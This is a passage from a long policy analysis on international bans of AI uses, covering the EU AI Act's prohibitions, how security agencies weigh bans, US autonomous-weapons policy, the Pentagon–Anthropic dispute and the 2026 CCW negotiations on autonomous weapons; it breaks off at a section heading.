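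The United States also put pressure on the EU. Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules in Paris in February 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs over digital regulation that August, and a senior EU official told the Financial Times in November that the EU had discussed changes to the Act with the Trump administration.

The content of the amendments suggests that European industry influenced them more than Washington did. The rules on general-purpose models, which mainly affect American companies, started on time. The AI Office gained powers over AI inside the largest platforms, most of which are American, and one of the new bans was a response to an American chatbot. The postponed rules apply to the banks, manufacturers and recruiters that make up much of European business. This evidence is not conclusive, because American companies also sell high-risk systems and gain from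 the delay, but it suggests that Washington could not dictate the list of bans.

### Do EU bans spread?

#### Companies

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. A company that wants to sell in Europe must follow EU rules there, and if making two versions of a product is expensive, it follows them everywhere. Foreign governments may later copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already comply. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, the regulator must be capable of enforcing its rules, and the rules must be strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move abroad, such as consumers, and the product must be hard to divide by market.

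Article 5 fails mainly on the last condition. Training a frontier model is so expensive that nobody is likely to train a separate one for Europe, so EU rules about training could well spread. But the bans mostly concern what a system does for a particular customer, and a company can switch that off country by country. During the Grok scandal, X blocked some editing of pictures of real people for all users, but it blocked the generation of images of real people in underwear only where the law forbade them.

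The nudification sites have even less reason to adopt one standard. The ten biggest had over 38 million visits in October 2026, a little over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). If these sites blocked every EU visitor, together they would keep about five sixths of their traffic.

Microsoft's decision in 2022 to withdraw, worldwide, a tool meant to read emotions from faces is only weak evidence on the other side. Microsoft gave scientific and ethical reasons, and it acted almost three years before the EU's ban applied, so the Act is unlikely to have caused the withdrawal.

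Foreign legislators have copied the Act's structure more readily than its bans. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems but has no list of prohibited practices. A Brazilian bill would ban some practices, including social scoring, but had not become law when the red lines post described it. CERRE says Bradford's 2023 book on the American, Chinese and European approaches "already appears dated", since the US government now wants much more control over AI than it did then.

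Some bans also spread without the EU's help. American and British law now requires platforms to remove AI-generated sexual images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, *Targeted and Ignored*, 2026).

On the whole, the Brussels effect looks weak for outright bans on particular uses of AI. It may be stronger for safety testing of general-purpose models, because one test can serve every market.

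#### Governments

Sceptics argue that bans on state conduct cannot spread through the market, because a police ministry sells nothing in Europe and so loses nothing by ignoring EU law. The record mostly supports this. China has not changed its policing because of Article 5, and Hungary passed its facial recognition law even though the Act binds it. Nor does Article 5 stop European companies from exporting systems that are banned in the EU. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold surveillance technology to China. A company that did so today would probably not break the AI Act if the technology was not used in Europe.

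But the claim is too strong in two respects. Governments sometimes copy such bans. Texas, for example, used wording close to the EU's when it forbade its public bodies to score citizens. The ban was easy for Texas to adopt because it had no such system and no plans for one.

Market pressure on companies can also lead a government to change its own conduct. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement under which companies sent personal data to the United States, because American intelligence agencies could read too much of it. Transatlantic business depended on these transfers, so in October 2022 President Joe Biden ordered new limits on electronic surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission then approved a new arrangement. Critics thought the changes modest, but the United States had changed the rules for its powerful intelligence agencies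 because a foreign court's ruling threatened commerce. A treaty could apply similar pressure by making some commercial benefit, such as access to a market or to chips, conditional on a state applying a ban to itself.

### Drafting a treaty with Article 5 in view

The wording of the nudification ban could be useful for a ban on AI help with biological weapons. Earlier proposals for behaviour bans would require developers to prove that a model will never do something, which they cannot do. The 2026 law is less demanding. A company that sells a system not intended to make the forbidden images breaks the ban only if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Which corrections count as reasonable depends partly on how the company distributes the system, including whether the release is open-source. China and France might accept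 a rule like this.

The standard would need to be stricter, though. Under the EU law, safeguards can be adequate if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of harm. A filter that stops 99% of attempts would greatly reduce fake nudes, but letting through the remaining 1% could be intolerable if the result was a pathogen.

Exceptions need to be drafted as carefully as the ban itself. The facial recognition rules at least name the permitted purposes and require outside approval and a written record, while the security exclusion does none of this. Negotiators who cannot avoid such an exclusion could keep the word "exclusively" and ask each government to name the agencies that use it, without saying what for.

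Article 5 also shows the danger of starting a ban before anyone can enforce it. During the EU's 18-month gap between the ban and its enforcement, people mainly learned that nothing happened to offenders. A treaty could avoid this by entering into force only after its parties had named their authorities and agreed on common tests, though that would take longer.

A ban is much easier to adopt and enforce in the EU than worldwide. EU law overrides national law, the Commission can take a government to court, and the court can impose daily fines. Treaties normally have no comparable means of enforcement. The EU could also add its two bans by majority vote, whereas an amendment to a treaty usually binds only the states that accept it. Above all, EU members do not expect to fight one another, so the problem of relative gains hardly arises. France can restrict its police's use of facial recognition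 without worrying that Germany will gain a military advantage.

Article 5 mostly restricts the sale and use of AI systems, whereas a limit on frontier training would have to restrict what companies build before they sell anything. The AI Act largely exempts that stage.

A treaty on frontier AI would in one respect be easier to enforce than Article 5, which requires authorities to watch thousands of employers, police forces and obscure websites, many of them offshore. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, they need enormous data centres to do it, and their governments know who they are.

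## How security agencies weigh a ban against operational needs

Armies and intelligence services seldom have to oppose an AI ban in public, because they usually see the draft before anyone outside the government does. For example, national governments added the security exclusion to the EU's AI Act in closed meetings. Each government holds similar closed discussions before its diplomats agree to a treaty.

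### Who reviews a draft

In the United States a proposed treaty goes through roughly four steps:

1. The State Department's negotiators ask for authority to negotiate, under a procedure called Circular 175. They attach a legal memorandum on what the treaty would require and whether Congress would have to pass new laws.
2. Other departments comment on the draft.
3. The staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, calls officials together to settle disagreements. Whatever they can't settle goes up to the departments' deputy heads and then to the cabinet.
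4. The president decides.

Other governments have their own procedures, but the questions are much the same everywhere:

| Who comments | What they have to answer |
|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Who else will join, and does the text conflict with existing treaties? |
| Defence ministry and military staff | Which present or future weapons and plans would the text forbid? |
| Intelligence agencies | Would we notice if a rival cheated, and what would inspectors learn about us? |
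| Nuclear weapons authorities | Does the text affect warning systems or the chain of command? |
| Justice ministry | Can we carry it out under current law? |
| Trade and finance ministries | What would it cost our companies? |

Intelligence agencies have a conflict of interest in assessing a ban. They judge whether anyone could detect violations, but they may also run the programmes that the ban would stop, and few people have the clearance to check their assessments.

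No American department has a formal veto, but a determined one can delay a text for months or get it rewritten, because officials at each level try to agree before they send a paper upwards. The armed forces have extra influence because senators ask the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, whether they support a treaty. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs backed the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests only after President John F. Kennedy promised, among other things, a vigorous programme of underground tests. In 1997 they opposed a ban on anti-personnel mines because they wanted the mines to defend South Korea. President Bill Clinton asked the other negotiators for exceptions and a delay, did not get them, and refused to sign.

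The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives a fair idea of who would comment on an AI ban today. President Donald Trump sent it in June 2026 to 15 officials, including the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the Department of War (the Pentagon). Of the 15, only the secretary of state has diplomacy as a main job.

In China the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. The foreign ministry has no authority over the commission, so Chinese diplomats cannot commit the armed forces to anything without Xi's approval. Outsiders know very little about how arguments about a ban reach him. In Europe each national government reviews a proposed ban itself, and defence and interior ministries then press their objections in Brussels through their country's ambassador.

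### The ledger

The agencies see four main drawbacks to a ban. They would give up a capability, including future uses that nobody can describe yet. Inspectors might learn secrets, such as how well a targeting system's sensors work. Joint operations with allies could become harder, and a rival might cheat.

Third, a ban could make it harder to work with allies that have not joined it. If Britain joined and the United States did not, a British officer might be unable to act on a target list that an American system had produced. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions addresses a similar problem by allowing its members to fight alongside states that still use them. An AI treaty would probably need a similar clause.

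The benefits of a ban are that it would also restrain the rival, reduce the danger of two automated systems starting a fight that neither government wanted, and make soldiers safer from their own unreliable equipment. But a state can achieve the last of these without a treaty, by ordering its own forces not to use systems that fail their tests. Much of the case that campaigners make to generals is that AI weapons are unreliable. That is an argument for better domestic rules, and a general can accept it and still oppose a treaty.

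A small calculation shows how the other entries fit together. Suppose that giving up the capability costs a state *C*, exposing its secrets costs *I*, and full restraint by its rival is worth *R*. If the chance that the rival keeps the ban is *p*, signing pays when

*pR* > *C* + *I*.

If *C* is 2 and *R* is 5, the agencies' advice depends on how likely they think the rival is to comply. Without inspections, they might put the chance at 30%. The expected benefit is then 1.5, which is less than *C*, so they advise against signing. Inspections might raise the chance to 80% and the expected benefit to 4. The ban is then worth having if the harm from exposed secrets is less than 2. The numbers are invented, but they help to explain why agencies often say that a ban is worthless without inspections and then object to the inspections.

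### Intelligence analysis of bulk data

An intelligence service collects far more messages, images and location records than its analysts can review. AI can translate and sort this material, and connect a name in one file with a face in another.

A general ban on using AI to analyze intelligence would do badly on almost every criterion, and no intelligence service that can afford such tools is likely to recommend giving them up. The capability is very valuable. An inspector would have to see what the service collects and from whom, which could expose its sources. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand pool much of their electronic intelligence, and a member that could not run AI over the shared data would become a less useful partner. Cheating would also be nearly impossible to detect, because the analysis takes place inside the service's own computers and leaves no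 physical evidence.

A ban on mass surveillance of a state's own population, by contrast, would leave foreign intelligence mostly unaffected, and a rival's compliance would hardly matter. The main benefit would go to the people under surveillance. Security agencies don't count that benefit when they weigh a ban, so courts and parliaments have to consider it.

In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in a case against the United Kingdom, that states may intercept communications in bulk if an independent body authorises the operation at the outset and others can supervise and review it. British agencies continued intercepting, so they can evidently work with outside authorisation when the law requires it, though the court did not require them to stop any activity altogether.

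### Target selection

The military argument for letting machines choose targets comes mostly from the war in Ukraine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from a Washington think tank, says drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and that attacking a target with one small drone can take three to six people. Most drones also depend on a radio link and become useless when the enemy jams it. A drone that finds its own target needs fewer people and no radio link.

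#### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, in Directive 3000.09. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most of them before formal development and again before the armed forces field them.

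The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit any particular weapon, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023). According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the earlier version did not require a "human in the loop" either, and the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement to the UN in which the United States explained that the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. A ship's gun that has seconds to shoot down a missile may need only a sailor to switch it on, while a strike in a crowded city may need someone to approve each target. This is sensible guidance for a commander, but it would be close to useless as a treaty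 rule because two armies could do opposite things and both call their level of judgment appropriate.

The directive's definitions are also unclear in borderline cases. It treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether an operator selected the targets.

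Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has taken part in drone strikes, and that officials can waive the reviews. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

#### What a ban would cost

Armies would benefit greatly from a rival's restraint here, since none wants to face swarms that it cannot jam. But a rival could easily cheat. Just Security describes the Altius, an American drone that can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, although its maker says that an operator makes the final decision to attack. An inspector looking at the drone could not tell whether its owner would leave that decision to an operator in a war.

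Unreliability worries soldiers because they may be its victims. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. But an army can address this problem by itself.

Even a narrow ban would now deprive armies of useful weapons. If a treaty required that a human always be able to stop a weapon, armies would have to give up drones that keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. They would probably find it easier to accept limits on where and for how long such drones may search for targets, but those limits would restrict the drones' use without prohibiting it.

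American investment runs counter to a ban. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the next budget request for it was about $54 billion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of having the command operating by October 2027. An institution of that size will be consulted in its own right on the next draft treaty, and almost none of the others consulted will have a budget that depends on the ban.

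### Cyber operations

AI agents can now search software for flaws. An agency that stopped using them for attacks would worry about losing the people and models it also needs for defence.

Inspection would do more harm for cyber weapons than in either of the other two cases, because a secret flaw in a rival's software is valuable only while the rival does not know about it, and showing it to an inspector could destroy that value. Violations are also hard to detect, because attackers route their work through other people's computers and victims may need months to find out who was responsible. In the formula, *I* is very high and *p* is low. Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber weapons altogether.

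The best argument for a limit is the risk of escalation. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and caused roughly $10 billion in damage. NotPetya did not use AI, but an AI agent that chooses its own route through foreign networks could also spread beyond its target, and it might enter a system that warns of nuclear attack. Washington and Beijing could each gain from a rule that no AI agent may enter the other's nuclear command network without a human's approval. But neither could verify that the other was complying, and their spies may well want access to those networks, so even this rule would be harder to agree on than it looks.

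### The forbidden uses of 2024

In October 2024 the Biden administration showed that security agencies can live with some outright bans. It issued a framework on AI in national security alongside a document called National Security Memorandum 25. The framework said that agencies must not use AI to:

- track people solely because they exercise rights such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer;
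- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, religion, sex or similar traits;
- infer someone's emotions, except for a lawful and justified reason;
- infer someone's religion, politics or sexuality from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained oversight;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence analysis based only on AI output without warning the reader;
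- remove humans from actions critical to a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Two of these items forbade only what was already unlawful, and others came with conditions. But the items on emotions and biometric data resemble bans in the EU's AI Act, from which European governments had exempted their own security services. For a time, American security agencies were under stricter AI rules on these points than European ones. The agencies presumably accepted the list because it left their main work alone. It did not forbid autonomous weapons, cyberattacks or the analysis of foreign data.

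The framework almost certainly ended after less than 20 months. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which would include the framework, although the memorandum did not name it. It bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but does not restrict lawful surveillance. It also promised a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The requirement for human action in nuclear decisions has firmer support, because Congress stated it as national policy in a defence law of December 2024.

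### China and Europe

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 or the 2024 list. Its civilian AI rules exclude the military, and its diplomats' definition of unacceptable weapons describes a proposed treaty, not what Chinese forces do. Chinese scholars could read Trump's memorandum immediately, and Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) analysed it within three weeks. Americans mostly have to guess at Chinese practice from military journals and purchasing notices, and an agency that has to guess will set *p* low.

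More information is public in Europe, though how much varies by country. In 2021, France's defence ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as those that could set or change their own rules of engagement. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions if a human commander sets their limits. This distinction is easier to apply than the US standard of "appropriate" human judgment, but it restricts commanders little, because few of them want fully autonomous weapons and most of the weapons they do want would be allowed.

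### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government fought in public over two AI bans, and both had been written by one of its suppliers, Anthropic.

American agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these two limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

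In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. For instance, American agencies can legally buy location records from data brokers, and AI could turn them into profiles of millions of people.

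The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should decide how the armed forces fight. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later wrote that the military "needs full access" to models inside its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that work without human involvement.

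Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government, or perhaps use a law for essential industries to force it to provide Claude. The threats are hard to reconcile because the first treats the company as dangerous and the second as indispensable. Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

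#### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two separate procurement laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had no good evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, writing "we are very close here".

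The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 on 25 September that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the majority's view, the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court had refused in April to suspend the designation, citing the risk of interfering during an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

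The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude and keep it out of defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three earlier rulings that had favoured the government.

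Neither court had to decide whether the armed forces should use AI for surveillance of Americans or autonomous killing. But at the May hearing a judge in the majority commented on reliability, saying that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The remark helped the Pentagon's case for removing Claude, but Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of weapons.

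#### How much it says about a treaty

The dispute seems to badly hurt the prospects for a treaty. The Pentagon rejected two limits that nobody could enforce, even though it said it did not want to do what they prohibited, so it would probably not welcome foreign inspectors.

The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's terms is only partial evidence that it would oppose a treaty, for two reasons. First, Anthropic's terms restricted only the United States, whereas a treaty would offer some restraint from China in return. Second, the Pentagon seemed to object less to the limits than to a company controlling them. Within days it reached an agreement with OpenAI that, according to Sam Altman, reflected similar principles on surveillance and the use of force. In a June memorandum, Trump made the objection to company control official policy by telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable or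 alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. A limit negotiated by the president would not violate that rule, although a future president's lawyers might still interpret the limit narrowly.

### Four ways to keep a free hand

An agency that cannot stop a ban will try to keep its own work out of reach. It has four main ways of doing so:

| Method | Example | What the agency keeps | What the treaty loses |
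|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from scope | The AI Act's clause on systems used exclusively for military or security purposes | Everything, without having to explain itself | Any view of the users most likely to do harm |
| Authorised exception | Small stocks under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Named activities, under conditions | Some of the ban, but with a record of what remains |
| Narrow definition | China's five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon | Whatever falls just outside | Relevance, as designers work around the wording |
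| Non-binding form | The American declaration of 2023 on military AI | The right to change its mind | Any assurance that restraint will last |

Security agencies find exclusion from the ban the most attractive option, but it would probably do the most damage to a treaty. If the United States and China both joined, an exclusion for an American agency would also cover China's Ministry of State Security. Agencies may still prefer exclusion because they are sure of their own plans and doubt that a rival would obey the ban anyway.

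Exceptions to a ban can work well if they have a countable limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each state keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. States must declare the sites, and inspectors visit them. A ban on AI help with biological weapons could treat biodefence laboratories similarly, by naming the laboratories that may use an unfiltered model. Such an exception would work much less well for bulk surveillance, because the names of targets are secret.

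CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include both drones and the software that assigns targets to them. A treaty that defined the weapon as only the munition would not cover a program that picked a thousand targets and sent an ordinary guided missile to each. CSIS wants the wider definition so that the United States can adopt such software properly, but a negotiator who wants to restrict the software needs the same definition.

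Governments can adopt and drop non-binding texts more easily than binding ones, as the fate of the 2024 framework showed. A non-binding text can still be useful when an agency would insist on being excluded from a binding one, because a commitment that covers the intelligence services may restrain them more than a law that exempts them.

### The agencies' best case and the critics'

If a rival broke a ban and won a battle with the prohibited weapons, soldiers would die, and the security agencies rather than the diplomats would be held responsible. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. Autonomous systems may also save lives. CSIS points out that when Iran shot down an American jet in April 2026, rescuing its crew of two took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, and that no rescue would have been needed if the jet had been unmanned.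 It adds that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every battle while the United States deliberates.

Some of the evidence about rivals' autonomous weapons is shaky. The CSIS paper says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security's account of the Russian drone in question, the V2U, relies on Ukrainian intelligence. Agencies that overestimate what a rival has will see a ban as more dangerous than it is, and so will a rival that overestimates the new American command.

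Critics object that the agencies write their own rules and can waive them, and that a new president can easily abolish those rules. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether "appropriate" judgment means a careful officer's decision or a tired officer's approval of a list. Human Rights Watch wants both national law and a treaty, so that the limits would not depend on who is in office. Critics can also argue that the agencies' fear of rivals reinforces itself, because an army that fields autonomous weapons in case others do gives those others the same reason to field them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American defence leaders expect to be forced into building such weapons if competitors do.

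The agencies make a convincing case against a ban covering bulk data and most cyber operations, where it would expose a great deal and nobody could verify compliance. Their case is much weaker for uses they say they have no interest in. If the Pentagon really does not want weapons that operate without human involvement, it would give up little by accepting a binding rule that also covered China. Insisting on keeping the option open gives Chinese agencies a reason to think the Pentagon does want such weapons.

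## Choosing where to negotiate and by what voting rule

A security agency that opposes a ban has the most power in a forum where every state must agree, because it can block the ban for everyone by persuading its own government. If a majority can adopt the treaty, the agency can only keep its own country from joining.

Governments that want to ban some use of AI have four main routes:

| Route | Who can block the text | Whom the result binds | How fast it has moved |
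|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus among all | Any one participant | States that ratify | Autonomous weapons: 13 years of talks, no treaty negotiations yet |
| Majority vote at the UN | Only a large group | States that ratify | Nuclear ban: under seven months from the Assembly's go-ahead to a text |
| Treaty among willing states | Only a large group of those taking part | States that ratify | Landmines: under a year from invitation to text |
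| Two-party talks | Either party | The two parties | New START: about a year |

The voting rule determines which states can block a text, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Supporters of consensus therefore argue that it is better to let the military powers help write the text, since they might then join.

Consensus is very hard to reach in a large group. If each of 128 states is 99% likely to accept a text, independently of the others, the chance that all accept it is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. The same text would be practically certain to win a two-thirds majority. Real objections are not independent, and in the talks on autonomous weapons they came mostly from a few governments known in advance.

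### Thirteen years in Geneva

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. They adopted their most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, in 2003.

The parties agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and first met to do so in May 2014. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017, and in 2019 it produced 11 guiding principles with no legal force. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning parts of a possible agreement that might or might not be binding.

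The experts met for 30 days over the next three years. During the March 2026 session, the number of states in favour of moving to negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. On 4 September the group adopted its report by consensus. The report included an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon and a requirement for control and human judgment.

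The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, reached consensus partly by deleting text the states could not agree on. A machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records one case. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in a paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He removed the whole paragraph, which covered manufacturing among other things, and suggested that it could return in future negotiations.

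#### What governments asked for

A week later, governments explained what they wanted next. Their statements are in another machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

**Russia** saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate argued that existing law already applies to these weapons, that the weapons could make war less harmful, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Russia wanted the expert group to continue as "a forum for discussions", and it opposed taking the subject to any other body.

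The United States asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings each year, separate subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the laws of war. It did not propose a treaty or any prohibition. By November, its counter-proposal was a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

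The American request has some merit, because nobody has settled when a human has really selected a target. But the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command should be running years before those five years are up, so any agreement would come long after the weapons and the units that use them are in place.

**China** gave one of the shortest statements. It supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". It did not call for a treaty or mention its own proposal to ban a narrow class of unacceptable weapons. China could be vague because it could count on Russia and the United States to object.

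**EU members** mostly wanted negotiations but disagreed about how hard to push for them. Austria said that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues" and asked for a protocol. France said the mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work towards whatever could win consensus. Italy looked ahead to negotiating a future instrument and called the CCW the right place for it.

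Several other governments strongly wanted to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. India wanted the experts to keep deliberating and feared that a second forum would create a rival set of rules.

#### The week of the review conference

On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

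Governments brought two timetables to the CCW's review conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

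Russia began by blocking the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) traces that dispute to the rights of observers. Delegates then moved behind closed doors, where the proposal became weaker with almost every draft. Løvold, who favours a treaty, gives the sequence:

| When | Wording under discussion | What supporters had lost |
|---|---|---|
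| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement that the aim was a treaty |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | Most of the new rules |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption that it would be a protocol |
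| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any promise of binding rules |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus | The words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

The Russian delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. This strengthened its bargaining position because it plainly could not concede, and the majority had to give way or end the week with nothing. The conference closed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November.

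Accounts of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons differ over who was to blame for the outcome, but they are compatible. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report, blames Russia. A report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) singles out the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate. Both governments opposed a binding treaty, but Russia objected to particular wording at the end of the talks, so the United States did not have to.

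#### What the new mandate is worth

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text. The parties will decide only after that whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

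The Swiss argument has a little merit, since the 2023 mandate asked for elements of an instrument and the new one asks for the instrument itself, so the experts should at least produce a complete draft. But the parties must agree by consensus on the draft, and again on its legal form, so a government that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can block a protocol in 2028.

The draft may prove more useful outside the CCW. Diplomats have spent years on definitions that the American and Russian delegations were able to accept, and another forum could adopt them without either government's permission.

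### Taking a blocked text to a vote

Governments have moved texts out of consensus bodies before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

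A vote can also produce a treaty that never takes effect. India blocked the comprehensive nuclear test ban in Geneva in August 1996, and within weeks the General Assembly adopted the text by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and 30 years later several of them, including the United States and China, have not. A majority vote can bypass a state's veto over the text, but requiring that state's ratification gives it a veto over entry into force.

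The CCW's own text may also offer a way forward. In September, Panama suggested that states look at Article 8 of the Convention, under which a conference to consider a new protocol is called if a majority of the parties agree, and all states are invited. One government could not prevent the conference, but it might still be able to block the protocol, because the parties have always adopted protocols by consensus and opponents would insist on that custom.

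#### How much support there really is

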